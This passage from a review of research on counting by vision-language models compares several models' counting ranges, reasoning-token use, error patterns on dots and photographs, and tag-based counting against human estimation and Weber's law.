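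The short ranges are easier to reconcile with estimation. A range of six or seven needs a w of about 0.06, which is more precise than a person's but may be achievable for a network given identical dots. The ranges are uncertain, though, because four of the models, including both Groks and Claude Sonnet 5, were tested on only four plain dot pictures per number, so one or two mistakes could shorten a range considerably. Grok 4.20 has the shortest range in the table, but it answered 66% of the dot pictures correctly, compared with 36% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the same pictures.

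### Reasoning tokens as counting time

People take longer to count a larger set, but they can estimate the size of a set shown only briefly. In a model, the nearest equivalent to counting time is the number of *reasoning tokens*, the units of text it generates before answering. Companies often hide this text but report its length.

Jia and colleagues asked for only a number, but most of the models generated hidden reasoning first. Gemini 3.7 Flash used a median of 480 reasoning tokens per picture overall and 3,146 for pictures of 150 dots, or about 21 tokens per dot, enough to note something about each one. The two Qwen models, which both had short ranges, used no reasoning tokens, so their answers are the study's closest equivalent to human estimates from a brief display.

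More reasoning does not guarantee a longer range. With 40 or more dots, Grok 4.20 used a median of 4,288 tokens, far more than either of the best Gemini models, and still counted less accurately. Jia and colleagues also tried turning reasoning off. GPT-5 mini's range fell from 7 to 2, and its accuracy on the dot pictures fell from 58% to 38%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's range fell from 7 to 4, but its accuracy on the dot pictures rose from 53% to 60%, another sign that the ranges are imprecise. Gemini 3.7 Flash would have been the most interesting case, but it still used about 500 tokens at its lowest setting, so nobody outside Google can say how precisely it would estimate 150 dots without reasoning.

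Models in an earlier comparison could not use this extra time effectively. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) showed people and four models pictures of one to eight irregular shapes, which were either separate or overlapping and either all one colour or each a different colour. People slowed down on the harder pictures but stayed fairly accurate, while the models became much less accurate. The correlation between people's response times and the models' accuracy was −0.97.

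That figure is less impressive than it looks. The reported significance level matches a correlation over just eight points, presumably one for each number of shapes. Any two measures that change steadily from one to eight would correlate strongly. The comparisons between kinds of picture are more informative:

- Different colours helped the models with overlapping shapes but did not significantly help people.
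- Models trained to reason reached 99.7% when the shapes were separate and differently coloured, but did not significantly improve on overlapping ones.
- A model that could crop the picture made no mistakes on separate shapes, but cropping did not help with overlapping ones either.

Budny and colleagues suggest that the models can go through objects one at a time only when each has its own description, such as "the red one" or "the blue one". That would explain why colour matters to a model but not to a person, who can look from one shape to the next. Newer models have replaced the ones in this study, but the finding implies that a model's ability to count depends on how easily it can keep track of individual objects, a factor Weber's law does not include.

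Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, used the number of reasoning tokens in place of response times. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had to count one to four letter Ts hidden among Ls, in pictures of up to 32 letters. GPT-5.5 was right 99.3% of the time and Claude 96.7%, with no significant tendency to miss targets. Both used more tokens when there were more Ts or more letters, and GPT-5.5 used over 1,000 on the most crowded pictures. This looks like a serial search, in which harder pictures take more work but don't produce more errors. But Wick collected no human data on this task and never asked for a count above four, so the experiment provides little evidence about how models count larger sets.

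In a related task, the models only had to say whether a red T was present among red Ls and black Ts. GPT-5.5's token use had a correlation of 0.73 with human response times over 16 conditions. People spend almost three times as long on each extra letter when the target is absent, because they have to keep looking until they have ruled it out. GPT-5.5 did the opposite, using about 5 tokens per extra letter when the target was present and 3 when it was absent. Wick takes this as a difference from human search, but the reversal may depend on the display. When all the letters were black, GPT-5.5 used 3.8 tokens per extra letter for present targets and 12.5 for absent ones, close to the human ratio.

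Token counts can also be uninformative. Claude Opus 4.8 sets the length of its own reasoning, and it used a median of only about five tokens per picture when searching for a red T. So few tokens could mean that the task needs little serial work, or that the network does the work without writing it out.

### Larger errors in photographs

Counting objects in photographs is much harder than counting dots. Every model in Jia and colleagues' study was close to perfect with up to four dots, but accuracy ranged from 60% to 90% with four objects in a photograph. The study used only 10 to 20 photographs for each number, and people may disagree about what counts as an object in some of them. The drop was clearer with larger numbers. Even the best models gave an exact answer for only about 20% of photographs with 61 to 80 objects.

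The table shows the average error of three models, as a share of the middle number in each range, and how often Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the exact count.

| Objects in the photograph | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.7 Flash, exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 25 | 5% | 13% | 17% | 70% |
| 26 to 40 | 6% | 12% | 17% | 48% |
| 41 to 60 | 8% | 25% | 33% | 33% |
| 61 to 80 | 8% | 26% | 26% | 23% |

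Gemini's errors resemble Weber's law only superficially. Its relative error grows little with the number of objects, but it gives the exact number too often. An observer who follows Weber's law with a relative error of 8% has a Weber fraction of about 0.1 and should give the exact number for a set of 70 about 6% of the time. Gemini did so almost four times as often. It seems to count some photographs exactly and make large mistakes on others, which together produce an average error like that of Weber noise. In Qwen and GPT-5 mini, relative error rises sharply above 40 objects.

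On photographs with 8 to 15 objects, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 75% of the time, but its average error across all answers was 3.5 objects. Its wrong answers therefore missed by 14 on average, which is about as many objects as the pictures contained. Noise on a number scale would not produce such errors, but a model might make them if it counted a different kind of object from the one the annotators had in mind.

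Other tests also found a few very large errors. *Root-mean-square error* gives large mistakes extra weight, and when errors follow a bell curve, it is only 1.25 times the average error. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) reports an average error of 4.4 and a root-mean-square error of 23.7 for Gemini 3.5 Flash on photographs, and 8.6 and 44.4 for GPT-5.4. Varying the number of objects would raise the ratio even for an observer who follows Weber's law, but it can't explain all of the increase. On the same test, the image generator GPT-Image-2 painted a mark on each object, and the total came from the marks. It had the same average error as GPT-5.4, but its root-mean-square error was only 15.6.

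In *UNICBench*, Rong, Han and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in older models. On pictures with more than 100 objects, GPT-5 was off by 312 on average, but its root-mean-square error was about 3,700, which is possible only if a few answers missed by thousands. Someone estimating a crowd of 500 might say 400 or 650, but would be unlikely to say 5,000. Averages over many pictures can therefore hide the mistakes that are least like a person's.

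### Which objects the models miss

Jia and colleagues gave the models a tool for tagging objects as they counted, because a wrong total does not show which objects a model missed or counted twice. A model could specify a point in the picture, and the software would draw a numbered tag there and return the tagged picture to the model. The researchers then compared each tag with the true positions of the objects.

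The models that could point accurately at objects in photographs erred mainly by missing some of them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite missed 38 of every 100 objects and tagged 4 twice, while Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 29 and tagged 2 twice. Children who are learning to count large sets also lose their place more often than they count an object twice. Skipping objects would explain undercounting even if the models don't represent number on a compressed scale.

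Other models had trouble placing tags accurately. Even the tags that counted as correct for GPT-5 mini were typically about 31 pixels from the object's centre in a picture 768 pixels high, and the standard dots had a radius of only 14 pixels. It also often tagged places with no object. Its accuracy on the dot pictures fell from 48% to 18% when it used tags, whereas Flash-Lite's rose from 36% to 50%.

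A model might decide on a total first and then draw that many tags. To test this, Jia and colleagues secretly removed one correct tag before returning the picture. Gemini 3.7 Flash tagged the missing object again in 84% of cases, and its final answer matched the number of visible tags just as often. Flash-Lite replaced the tag in 57% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 33%. This is good evidence that Gemini 3.7 Flash uses the tags to count.

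Gemini 3.7 Flash counted large sets less well when it had to write out its steps, and its exact-counting range fell from 150 to 80. In 6 of its 30 replies for 80 or more dots, it went through the picture row by row and got the exact number every time. In the other 24, it divided the picture into regions, estimated each one and added the estimates. Only eight of those 24 answers were exact, and the 24 were about seven dots too low on average. If the errors in the regions were independent, dividing 100 dots into four equal groups would halve the spread of the estimated total. But it would not reduce a consistent undercount, because the shortfalls add up.

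The arrangement of the dots also affected counting and direct answers differently. With tags, Flash-Lite was right on 90% of regular arrangements, 79% of random ones and 71% of clustered ones. When it answered directly, the order reversed, with 51% right for regular, 58% for random and 67% for clustered. Regular rows help someone keep track of which dots they have already counted, but they don't necessarily help someone who takes in the whole set at once. When answering directly, Flash-Lite gave the same answer for a picture and its mirror image only 36% of the time, so some of its "noise" comes from features of the picture unrelated to number.

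The evidence for omissions has two limits. First, annotators marked only the approximate centre of each object in the photographs, so a tag on one end of a long object could count as both an omission and a false tag. Second, the researchers observed omissions only when the models used tags. In photographs, the number of tags matched the same model's direct answer only 10% to 53% of the time, so the hidden process behind a direct answer may fail in other ways.
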